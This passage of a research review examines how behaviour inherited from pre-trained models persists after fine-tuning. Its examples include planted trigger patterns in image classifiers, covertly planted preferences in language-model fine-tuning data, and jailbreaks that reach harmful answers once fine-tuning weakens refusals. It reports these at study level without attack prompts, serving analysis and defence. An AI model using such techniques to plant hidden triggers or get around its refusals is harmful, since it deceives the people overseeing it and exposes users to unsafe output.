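Here $C$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the square to picture $x$, and $y$ is the correct label. The formula gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the classifier gets wrong once the square is added. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and adding the square makes it mislabel 90 of those 900, the rate is 10%. Even a network from the clean source model would rarely have a rate of exactly zero, because the square can hide something important, so the evidence of inheritance is the difference between the two networks' rates.

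This success rate differs from the drop in accuracy that Gu and colleagues measured. The drop in accuracy is a net figure, so pictures that the network classifies correctly only with the square present offset some of the errors the square causes. The success rate doesn't count those pictures. It also doesn't count changes in the output that leave the label the same, such as when the mesh shadow raised the taxiway classifier's confidence in a real vehicle from 90% to 93%.

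With fixed-feature transfer, the networks from the altered source model had higher success rates across the target datasets. Their rates were also higher with full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller. Salman and colleagues show the rates, averaged over five training runs, only in charts, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

The result for full fine-tuning also depends on the network design. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other standard designs, using CIFAR-10 as the target. The square still had an effect with fixed-feature transfer, but under full fine-tuning every design other than ResNet-18 seemed more robust to it. The main text used only ResNet-18, so its full fine-tuning results may overstate the effect on other designs.

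The training settings also matter. Salman and colleagues used the same settings to fine-tune the full network as to train the last layer alone. Larger steps or longer training would have moved the shared weights further and might have weakened the inherited response. In their fixed-feature networks, the weights stayed fixed, but batch normalisation still updated the running averages it uses to rescale the network's internal values, so the features could shift a little to suit the target data.

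Putting the square on more dog pictures made the source model more sensitive to it. Unexpectedly, after adaptation to CIFAR-10, sensitivity showed no clear relation to how often the square had appeared in ImageNet, and altering even a small fraction of the pictures was enough to produce an effect. This may be because pre-training needs only enough examples to form a detector, and the new last layer then determines how much the detector matters. The test covered only one pattern and one target dataset, but if the result holds for other patterns, a developer can't dismiss a feature just because it was rare in the source data or because the source model reacted to it only weakly.

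### Adding the pattern to the target data

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the response by adding squares to the target training pictures at random, equally often in every class. The square was then unrelated to the label, so any response to it that pushed the network towards one class increased the training error.

This corrected the problem with full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove the effect with fixed-feature transfer. The failure is a little surprising, because a new last layer can cancel some unwanted responses. If one entry of $h(x)$ detected squares and did nothing else, training could equalise its weights. Most likely, the square also changes other entries that the last layer uses to tell the target classes apart, and training cannot remove their influence without losing accuracy. Full fine-tuning can change the earlier layers so that the square no longer disturbs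 those entries.

For the taxiway classifier, the equivalent would be to add mesh shadows to equal proportions of the sign, vehicle and clear-taxiway pictures, then fine-tune every weight, but someone would first have to identify mesh as a possible problem.

### People with dogs, and gender with age

A yellow square is an unusually simple pattern, so Salman and colleagues also used correlations between things that occur naturally in photographs. They selected the source pictures to make each correlation stronger than usual.

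In one experiment, researchers trained source models to distinguish cats from dogs using MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the biased source dataset, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The control dataset contained no people. The picture counts in an appendix table do not match this description. The researchers then adapted both source models to 485 cat pictures and 485 dog pictures, none showing people. With both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, the network adapted from the biased source model remained highly sensitive to people.

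This experiment has an advantage over the one with the yellow square, because the people in the test photographs were part of the original scenes. But photographs with people also differ from other photographs in many other ways, such as having more furniture or leashes. Even the control source model, which was trained on no photographs of people, was slightly sensitive to them, and Salman and colleagues suspected that other objects in the pictures were the cause. Comparing the two source models is therefore more informative than measuring the sensitivity of either one alone.

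The other experiment used CelebA, where older men and younger women are over-represented. Salman and colleagues built a source dataset of 10,000 faces that exaggerated this pattern, with 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The control dataset had 2,500 faces in each group. They trained source models to classify faces as old or young, then adapted them to new sets of 10,000 faces, each with equal numbers of old and young people. One set contained only women, one was 20% men, and one was half men.

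The mix of men and women in the target data changed which gender the adapted networks favoured, but networks adapted from the biased source model were always more sensitive to gender than those adapted from the control. This held with full fine-tuning, and even when the target data were balanced by both gender and age. Balancing had removed the response to the yellow square under the same kind of fine-tuning, so a method that works for one feature may not work for a subtler one.

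Both experiments used the same task for source and target, which was telling cats from dogs in one and old faces from young faces in the other. The source model had already learned a rule for the target task, and the unwanted correlation was part of that rule. This probably makes inheritance easier than in the taxiway case, where the source task was to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and the target task has three classes of its own.

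Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, gave the source and target models different tasks. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the gender of CelebA faces, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 11 other attributes, with 1,024 pictures per attribute. For each attribute, they compared the false-positive rates for women and men, such as how often the network wrongly detected bags under the eyes.

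For four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), the gap between women and men was larger in the network that had first learned gender than in any of the three controls. This extra gap was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and when it was harder to see than gender. The extra gap shrank with more target data, disappearing at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

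Changing the mix of target pictures also helped. One test used MoCo, a source model pre-trained without labels. When women made up 20% of the people with eyebags in the target data, the difference in false-positive rates was −0.46, meaning the network over-reported eyebags in men. Raising the share to 30% reduced the difference to −0.27, and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was −0.05, and the AUC fell slightly to 0.85.

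Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found bias persisting on balanced data because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square result but not the CelebA result, which also appeared with full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as the eyebags task needed. Two other differences may explain the disagreement. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best step size and weight decay for each kind of task, whereas Salman and colleagues used fixed settings. Also, a source model that already classifies age starts close to a good solution, so training it on age again produces little error and changes its weights less.

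The advice to collect more data also has a limit, because the new data may not contain the unwanted cue. Every CelebA picture shows a face with a gender, so each additional picture gives training some information about that cue. If the manufacturer collected 60,000 taxiway pictures instead of 6,000 and none contained mesh, the extra pictures might change the mesh detector by accident, but they would not directly penalise its effect on the output.

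### Patterns that ImageNet supplied unaided

The experiments closest to the taxiway example used unmodified ImageNet. Salman and colleagues looked for patterns that were associated with an ImageNet class and easy to paste onto a picture. They confirmed that pasting each pattern onto ImageNet pictures made the source model predict the associated class more often. For example, a chain-like pattern increased predictions of "chainlink fence". They then pasted the same patterns onto test pictures from other datasets and compared adapted networks with networks trained from scratch.

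| Pasted pattern | ImageNet class | Target datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-like mesh | Chainlink fence | CIFAR-10, Birdsnap, Flowers, Food-101, SUN397 |
| Yellow circle | Tennis ball | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FGVC Aircraft, Birdsnap, SUN397 |
| Hat | Cowboy hat | CIFAR-10 |

CIFAR-10's ten classes include animals and vehicles, but no fences or tennis balls. Each class is equally common in the test set, so an accurate network should choose each one about 10% of the time. When mesh was added to every test picture, the adapted networks chose one class far too often, under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The networks trained from scratch still spread their answers almost evenly. Salman and colleagues report the same contrast for the other patterns and datasets in the table.

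This is the most direct evidence of residual behaviour from an ordinary source model. Nobody planted the mesh detector, and it changed the output even though it was not useful for the target task. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing than those for most of the other datasets because 50,000 training pictures are enough to train a competent classifier from scratch. A network trained from scratch on the small Flowers dataset would be a much weaker control. SUN397 has a different problem, which is that its scenes include tennis courts, so its training pictures may well have included chain-link fences and tennis balls.

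The measure also misses errors that leave the answers evenly spread. If mesh made a control network call half the cats dogs and half the dogs cats, its accuracy on both classes would halve, but the spread of its answers would not change. The experiment therefore shows that pre-training caused a bias towards particular classes, but not that mesh was harmless to the networks trained from scratch.

It also does not explain why the adapted networks favoured one class over another. The cause might be the last layer's random starting weights or a faint resemblance between mesh and something in CIFAR-10. Repeated training runs would help distinguish these causes, because a resemblance should lead the networks to favour the same class every time.

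Salman and colleagues chose these patterns because they expected the source model to react to them. The experiments show that an unaltered source model can pass on such reactions, but they cannot show what share of its features would do the same.

### Do pasted patterns stand for real scenes?

Pasting a pattern onto a picture isolates the pattern's effect because nothing else changes, but it also creates pictures that no camera would take. The mesh in these tests lay over the whole picture, in front of everything else. A real fence might be out of focus, half hidden by a parked van, or visible only in one corner. A mesh shadow on a taxiway would be even fainter and stretched by perspective, and it would darken the surface without hiding it.

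A pasted pattern can exaggerate a network's reaction to a real one, because pasting creates hard edges and covers objects. It can also understate the reaction, because real fences come with posts, grass and open ground behind them, and a network pretrained on ImageNet may have learned to respond to the whole combination. Comparing the network with a control removes some of this doubt, since hard edges and covered objects should affect both. But the comparison cannot show how often the real pattern would be strong enough to change an answer.

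Some evidence comes from real scenes. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and their American network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. However, this was a single photograph, tested on the source model rather than the Swedish network. The MS-COCO experiment is more relevant because the people in its test pictures were part of the original scenes and its networks had been adapted.

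Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used both kinds of test. They trained new linear classifiers on the features of several source models, which amounts to fixed-feature transfer. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck. With features from CLIP, the classifier correctly classified 85.0% of the original pictures and 80.5% after a logo was added to each. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so features for writing would have been useful in its training.

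Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the task of distinguishing 16 kinds of fish. They kept only the test photographs that had people in them, pasted nothing into them, and rebalanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with features from a source model called SimCLR, and from 83.1% to 75.6% with features from another called BarlowTwins. Both source models had learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same photograph. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that this encouraged the models to rely on a person in the middle of the picture. A source model trained with labels generally gave steadier results.

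The natural change lowered performance by 3.6 points with SimCLR and 7.5 with BarlowTwins, while the pasted logo lowered it by 4.5 with CLIP. The drops were of a similar order, although the tasks and source models were different. The target data contributed in both cases, because logos appeared in some of the original truck pictures and people in some of the fish pictures, so the new classifier could learn to connect them with particular classes. Pre-training supplied features that made these connections easy to learn, as it did with the faces on Waterbirds.

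*Escaping the SpuriVerse (2025)* describes 124 misleading cues found in questions about real-world images and tests 15 large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on these cues. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped models handle misleading cues they had not encountered before, but somewhat reduced their overall performance. These results are evidence that real-world patterns, as well as artificial ones, can mislead large models. They do not show whether a model inherited a particular cue from pre-training or learned it later.

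### Hospitals' fingerprints in medical images

The planted-square and ImageNet experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used convolutional networks that are small by 2026 standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large source model intended for many different tasks. Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence on whether these models also pass on unwanted features.

Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on the frozen features of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, all of patients without COVID-19, with 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection, which included all the COVID-19 cases. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the Institutes correctly. On the GitHub X-rays, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients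 who did not have it.

Kauffmann and colleagues then traced which parts of two pictures made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 cases, it was often writing on the X-rays. This finding goes further than the text-detecting units that Bykov and colleagues found in their X-ray network, because it is accompanied by wrong diagnoses. The evidence is still indirect, because Kauffmann and colleagues did not report adding text to healthy patients' X-rays, and the way they combined the data could lead any classifier to treat signs of the GitHub collection as signs of disease.

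In pathology, the unwanted feature is often the hospital. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in the picture. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 unaltered image patches showing five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and computed

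$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average patch had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The model Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its features with 99.3% accuracy.

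These features affected the answers. de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the centre had no effect on the model, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre for the cancer types they analysed. For Phikon-v2, the figure was more than 95% among the closest of these neighbours.

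The test is realistic because nobody changed the images, but it has no from-scratch control. A network trained only on the 2,000 patches would also have seen the stains and might have learned to use them. The study therefore shows that foundation models carry a feature that no diagnosis requires and that this feature contributes to errors. It does not measure how much worse those errors are than they would be without pre-training.

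Later work suggests that the problem is common but can be reduced. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench (2025)* cites Kömen and colleagues' analysis of 20 pathology models, none of which was fully robust. Accuracy still dropped between centres after corrections to both the stain colours and the features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance (2026)* reports that fine-tuning aimed at this problem raised a similar robustness index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366.

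### Vision-language models

The method of pre-training seems to matter as well as the data. Ranjit and Ray (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared source models of different sizes and kinds. Models trained with labels on larger datasets, such as ImageNet-21k, were more likely to keep their biases after fine-tuning than models trained without labels. Kauffmann and colleagues found their label-trained model steadier, but the two results need not conflict, because a source model could do well on one study's measure and badly on the other's. Kauffmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy depended on a misleading cue in frozen features, while Ranjit and Ray measured which associations survived fine-tuning.

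Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether typical vision-language systems built on more socially biased CLIP models produce more biased captions and answers. They took ten CLIP models with similar general performance but different levels of social bias, and connected each to the same language model. They froze both models and trained only a small network between them, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on visual questions and instructions.

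Ramos and colleagues found no reliable relationship. Across 28 combinations of bias measure, task and demographic attribute, the strongest rank correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06, and most were weak. They attribute this to the frozen language model, because the connecting network has to translate every CLIP model's features into a form that the language model can use, which makes the results alike. The average similarity between the systems' representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

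This study balances the earlier experiments by showing that frozen features need not carry a source model's overall level of bias into the final system. It is weaker evidence against residual behaviour in general. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared overall bias scores rather than following a particular feature, and two systems with a similarity of 0.994 could still react differently to one unusual pattern. A closer equivalent of the mesh test would add the same pattern to the same pictures and compare the captions from systems built on different CLIP models.

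## Do language models adapted to one job keep their other abilities?

Language models adapted to one job usually keep many of their other abilities, and users can often reach those abilities just by asking. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pre-training on a vast collection of text gives it many abilities, such as translation, arithmetic and programming. A developer who then adapts it to a single use often leaves the other abilities in place. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping assistants that give coding advice.

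Old abilities can affect the output more easily in a fine-tuned language model than in the taxiway classifier, which lost its original output layer. Developers normally keep a language model's output layer because the new job also consists of writing text. The old abilities are also easier to trigger, since any customer can type a request for a Python script into the box meant for questions about refunds, while mesh appears in front of the classifier's camera only by chance.

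The from-scratch control is also much less useful for language models. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models from random weights on specialist data alone, and the models scored close to 0% because they never learned basic language. The practical alternative is to compare the adapted model with its source model.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of what fine-tuning does to existing abilities, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They proposed that fine-tuning rarely alters an ability and usually adds a small transformation on top of it, which they called a wrapper. If $f$ is the function the source model computes and $g$ is the wrapper, the adapted model computes $g(f(x))$.

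One of the tasks studied was counting letters. Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b's. If every training string contains exactly three more b's than a's, the model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding three. Fine-tuning has then left the old ability intact and only added a wrapper, the step that adds three. Given a new string with five of each letter, the model answers eight instead of five.

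Jain and colleagues found that they could often remove the wrapper by deleting a few weights or units, which returned the model to its original task. Further training on some of the pre-training data also revived the old ability within a few gradient steps. They ran most of these tests on artificial tasks, using models that either had the ability written directly into their weights or learned it from an invented grammar. They also found supporting results in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their fine-tuning used small steps, often a tenth to a thousandth of the size used in pre-training, which favours small changes.

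### Models stop using an ability before they lose it

Newer work suggests that the wrapper account describes an early stage of fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, researchers pre-trained small models on an artificial grammar with six equivalent rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. At first, about half the expansions in the models' output used the three omitted rules, but that share soon fell almost to zero. When given text that used the omitted rules, however, the models could still predict what came next about as well as possible. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training.

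They explain the gap by the way updates add up. The optimizer Adam makes each update roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. Updates that all push a weight in the same direction move it a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while updates in random directions partly cancel and move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To cover a distance $d$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

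steps. If steady updates need 100 steps, random ones need about 10,000. The training data consistently discourage the model from producing the deleted rules, but they neither protect nor attack its ability to read them, so only random drift wears that ability away. The theory predicts that tripling the learning rate should make the first change three times as fast and the second nine times as fast, and runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

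A deep network can therefore lose an unused ability through either weight decay or random drift. The linear classifier had no such drift in its unused directions.

The researchers saw a similar sequence in a small model pre-trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily if it returned later. English and Turkish gave similar results. Tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of published programming models, showed a delay between the loss of output and the loss of representation only in limited cases, so it is unclear how long that delay lasts in a large commercial model.

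Fine-tuning a model for one job can also seriously damage other abilities that users want. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. On a test of following difficult instructions, the score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. But these scores measure only the models' answers, not what the models still hold internally.

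An average score is also a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular request. *HyperRepair* (2026), which presents a method for recovering general abilities after fine-tuning, cites work by Harmon and colleagues showing that an overall score can hide gains on some examples and losses on others. A shopping assistant whose programming score has dropped by 30 points may still write a good short script.

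How much a model forgets depends partly on the developer's choices. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that models with enough capacity forget much less when training also holds them to their earlier behaviour on pre-training data. Text generated by the model itself can replace the original data. Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters, far smaller than current language models. A developer who used this method to preserve a shopping assistant's French would presumably also preserve its ability to program.

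### How often do models answer requests outside their job?

The largest set of measurements comes from models narrowed by instructions alone, which is not transfer learning. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave each model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message, without changing the model's weights. They wrote 21 of these prompts for roles such as banking assistant and medical scheduler, each stating which requests to accept and which to refuse.

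They then asked 3,351 exam questions that had nothing to do with these roles. In a second version, another language model reworded each question to look like part of the role's work without changing the underlying problem. For example, a mathematics problem might become a puzzle about booking appointments. The table shows the share of English requests that some of the models did not refuse, calculated from the reported refusal and acceptance rates.

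| Model | Requests within the role | Plain off-topic questions | Disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
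| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The rates vary so much that no single figure describes language models in general. Mistral did fairly well on disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate requests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on when models used their abilities, but did not alter the abilities themselves. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user's message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3's acceptance rate for disguised questions dropped from 95.8% to 14.6%, and it still accepted 98.3% of legitimate requests. With Gemma-3 (27B), the same sentence cut acceptance of legitimate requests from 74% to 37%.

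Yunis and colleagues tested narrowing by training as well as by prompt. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In one pair of experiments, they adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct either to classification and writing tasks or to mathematics and programming. In each case the training data included the other group of tasks as examples to refuse. They then tested the models on off-topic requests of kinds missing from the training data, such as general questions and recipes. These are the shares that the models did not refuse:

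| Method | Job: classification and writing | Job: mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 58% | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72% | 48% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46% | 22% |
| Circuit breakers | 21% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 46% | 36% |
| Separate classifier (probe) | 9% | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a set answer, in this case a fixed refusal for off-topic requests. The models refused 95% and 99% of off-topic requests of the kinds in the training data. On unfamiliar kinds, the model adapted to classification and writing refused less often than the model with only a prompt. The results vary widely between tasks, so the ranking of methods is uncertain, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests is large. A developer who tested refusals only on the kinds of request used in training would have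 concluded that the models refused nearly all off-topic requests.

These models were explicitly trained to refuse, unlike many adapted models. One of Sasaki and colleagues' comparison models is closer to ordinary transfer learning, because it was fine-tuned only on medical instructions and answers. They asked it harmful questions, which are outside a medical assistant's job. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.0% to 9.0% on one set of these questions and from 4.6% to 18.9% on another. With jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the rates rose from 18.1% and 10.2% to around 60%.

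All four models tested gave more unsafe answers to the plain questions after medical fine-tuning. The jailbreak results were less consistent, with almost no change in the smallest Llama. Fine-tuning most likely weakened refusals learned in earlier safety training but left the underlying knowledge available. Jain and colleagues had warned that this could happen even when the new task seemed unrelated to safety. The models would probably answer harmless off-topic requests, such as a request for code, even more often, because source models have little reason to refuse them.

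### Training a model to stay in scope

The simplest way to improve supervised fine-tuning is to use a wider range of refusal examples. Yunis and colleagues found that it worked much better on unfamiliar requests when the training data contained more kinds of off-topic task. This is like adding mesh to the taxiway pictures, except that a developer needn't foresee each request exactly, because refusal can generalise from varied examples.

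They also found that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, mainly changed the model's internal values for the last few tokens of a prompt. The model processed the rest of an off-topic request much as it had before, so a cleverly worded prompt could still trigger the old ability.

Circuit breakers change that processing directly. For an off-topic request $x$, let $r_0(x)$ be the internal values that the source model computes and $r(x)$ those of the model in training. The method reduces

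$$L_{\text{reject}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_0(x), r(x))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the model's response to off-topic requests away from its original direction. A second term keeps its response to legitimate requests close to the original. When the method works, the model often answers an off-topic request by repeating a word over and over, which Yunis and colleagues count as a refusal. They found circuit breakers more robust than fine-tuning to manipulative prompts, but difficult to tune.

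The probe in the table reads the internal values of an unchanged model and blocks requests that it classes as off-topic. It gave the lowest rates in one experiment and nearly the lowest in the other, but it also blocked 19% of legitimate classification and writing requests. The model keeps all its abilities, so protection depends entirely on how accurately the probe classifies requests.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to remove everything outside the job. Their method has the model generate varied text, then trains it to make all next tokens about equally likely on that text. At the same time, it fine-tunes the model on the abilities to keep. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, the combined loss is

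$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own text}}[\log p(x)] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{job data}}[\log p(x)]$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance between forgetting and keeping. *Forgetting in Language Models* uses self-generated text to preserve a model's abilities, and here the same kind of text serves to erase them. The finished system returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's predictions are close to uniform.

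The medical models kept roughly their original medical performance and gave unsafe answers to at most 1% of harmful questions, with or without jailbreaks. They lost other abilities unevenly. OLMo-2-7B, the largest, fell from 71.3% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems, but only from 76.3% to 47.9% on four-option science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Many of the general requests that the models still answered concerned health or biology. Abilities that overlap with the job are evidently harder to remove, because the training must also preserve the closely related abilities that the job needs.

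Further fine-tuning weakened even the successful removal. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models again on 400 general-purpose instructions, its rate of unsafe answers rose to about 40%. They conclude that the removal training had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. A company that adapts such a model to its own products may therefore restore abilities that the supplier believed it had removed.

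### Behaviour that the fine-tuning data introduce

Unwanted behaviour in an adapted language model can come from the fine-tuning data rather than from pre-training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples designed to create a preference for Ronald Reagan. People and language models had screened the examples to remove any visible connection to him. The share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favourite leader still rose from 9.4% before fine-tuning to 98.4% afterwards.

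Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, found that training a model on code after pre-training also changed its choices between ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", in prompts unrelated to programming. When they trained a fresh copy of the source model on 5,664 of these one-word choices, it scored 5.34 points higher on a coding test than a control trained on the same words shuffled among the prompts. The word choices therefore carried information about the coding update.

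Neither effect is residual behaviour as defined here. Giving the same prompts to the source model is usually enough to distinguish such effects from residual behaviour, but the medical models of Sasaki and colleagues are a mixed case. Their source models refused most harmful questions, so comparing answers alone would suggest that medical fine-tuning had created the unsafe behaviour, when it had probably only weakened the refusals. An engineer would need to check what the source model can do when its refusals fail, as well as what it normally does.

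### When is a retained ability a fault?

Suppose a retailer requires its assistant to answer customers' questions about their orders. A customer asks, in misspelled Portuguese, how much she will get back if she returns three of five discounted shirts. The assistant must understand Portuguese, cope with misspellings and do some arithmetic, even if no requirement mentions these abilities. Companies start from general models largely because a small set of customer-service conversations can't teach all this. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes that one request can depend on both the new skill and an old one, and losing either can spoil the answer.

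Writing a script for another customer's homework meets no requirement, so it is residual behaviour. The harm may be only a fraction of a cent of wasted computing. Residual behaviour is more serious if a medical chatbot explains how to make a poison, or if other software acts on the model's output without a person reading it first.

An ability that is a fault in one conversation can be useful in another. If a customer pastes in an error message from the retailer's website, the assistant may need to understand code to help. The retailer therefore has a reason to restrict how the assistant uses its programming ability, but not to remove it.

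For some jobs, the developer can avoid open-ended text. A company that only wants to sort incoming emails into five folders can replace the language model's output layer with a five-class one. The model can then no longer write a script, but its retained features may still cause it to put an email in the wrong folder.

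## How often does transfer learning leave residual behaviour?

Existing experiments show that transfer learning can leave residual behaviour, but they do not give a general rate. One difficulty is that "how often" can refer to three different quantities:

- The network rate is the share of adapted networks that have any residual behaviour.
- The feature rate is the share of a source model's features that still affect the adapted network's output without serving a requirement.
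- The input rate is the share of operating inputs on which such a feature changes the output.

These rates can differ enormously for the same network. Suppose the taxiway classifier's source model has 1,000 features, and each has a 1% chance of causing residual behaviour after adaptation, independently of the others. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

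so almost every network adapted from that model would have some. Even with a 0.1% chance per feature, the network rate would be about 63%. Now suppose that mesh shadows change the label of one taxiway picture in 100,000. If the camera takes one picture a second and the aircraft taxis for 20 minutes per flight, there will be a wrong label about once in 83 flights. An airline would care most about that last figure, and it cannot be worked out from the other two rates.

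The network and feature rates also depend on how large an effect must be to count. With enough test pictures, researchers could probably detect some tiny inherited effect in nearly any adapted network.

The experiments on image classifiers don't measure any of these rates directly. Salman and colleagues did not report how many patterns they considered, so a feature rate can't be calculated. Their attack success rates are shares of inputs, but they added the pattern to every test picture, so the rates don't show how often it would cause errors in ordinary use. The rates at which language models answer off-topic questions have a similar limitation, because researchers chose the questions instead of sampling them from real customers.

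Wang and Russakovsky found inherited gender bias in 4 of 11 facial attributes, but this is only the share of target tasks affected by one known source feature. The sample is also small, so even if the 11 attributes had been selected at random, the 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 15% to 65%. The selection was not random, because Wang and Russakovsky excluded attributes that were very rare or very common, inconsistently labelled, or different in appearance between men and women.

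### Social bias in language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether social bias in a language model predicts bias after fine-tuning, and mostly found that it does not. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies, using more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the model recognised people whose biographies had originally used "she" and "he". They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to flag toxic comments, using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless mentions of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Jewish".

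Steed and colleagues then altered the source model before fine-tuning. In some runs they replaced its weights with random ones, as a from-scratch control. In others they added noise to its word representations or applied an algorithm designed to remove bias from them. The bias of the finished occupation classifier hardly changed. Across the 28 occupations, its correlation with the bias of the from-scratch control was 0.93. Even when they applied the debiasing algorithm at 50 times its standard strength, the correlation with the original result was 0.96.

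The occupation control was fairly good, with 80.4% accuracy against 86.3% for the pre-trained classifier. The toxicity control was much weaker, with 67.4% against 94.3%, and its biases correlated at only 0.64 with those of the pre-trained classifier.

Bias in the unaltered source model correlated with bias after fine-tuning, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. In a regression, the target data accounted for most of this correlation, because it contained many of the same stereotypes as the pre-training text. For occupations, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A large reduction in the source model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction to that expected if bias were inherited. Inheritance was clearer for toxic comments. An increase of one standard deviation in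 the source model's negativity towards a term went with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in the term's toxic mentions in the target data.

The result was very different when Steed and colleagues removed all mentions of the identity terms from the target data. They compared the resulting biases with those of the pre-trained classifier fine-tuned on the full data. The biases of the control trained from scratch no longer resembled that baseline (correlation 0.09). The pre-trained classifier fine-tuned on the reduced data kept nearly the same pattern (correlation 0.93), and it labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic.

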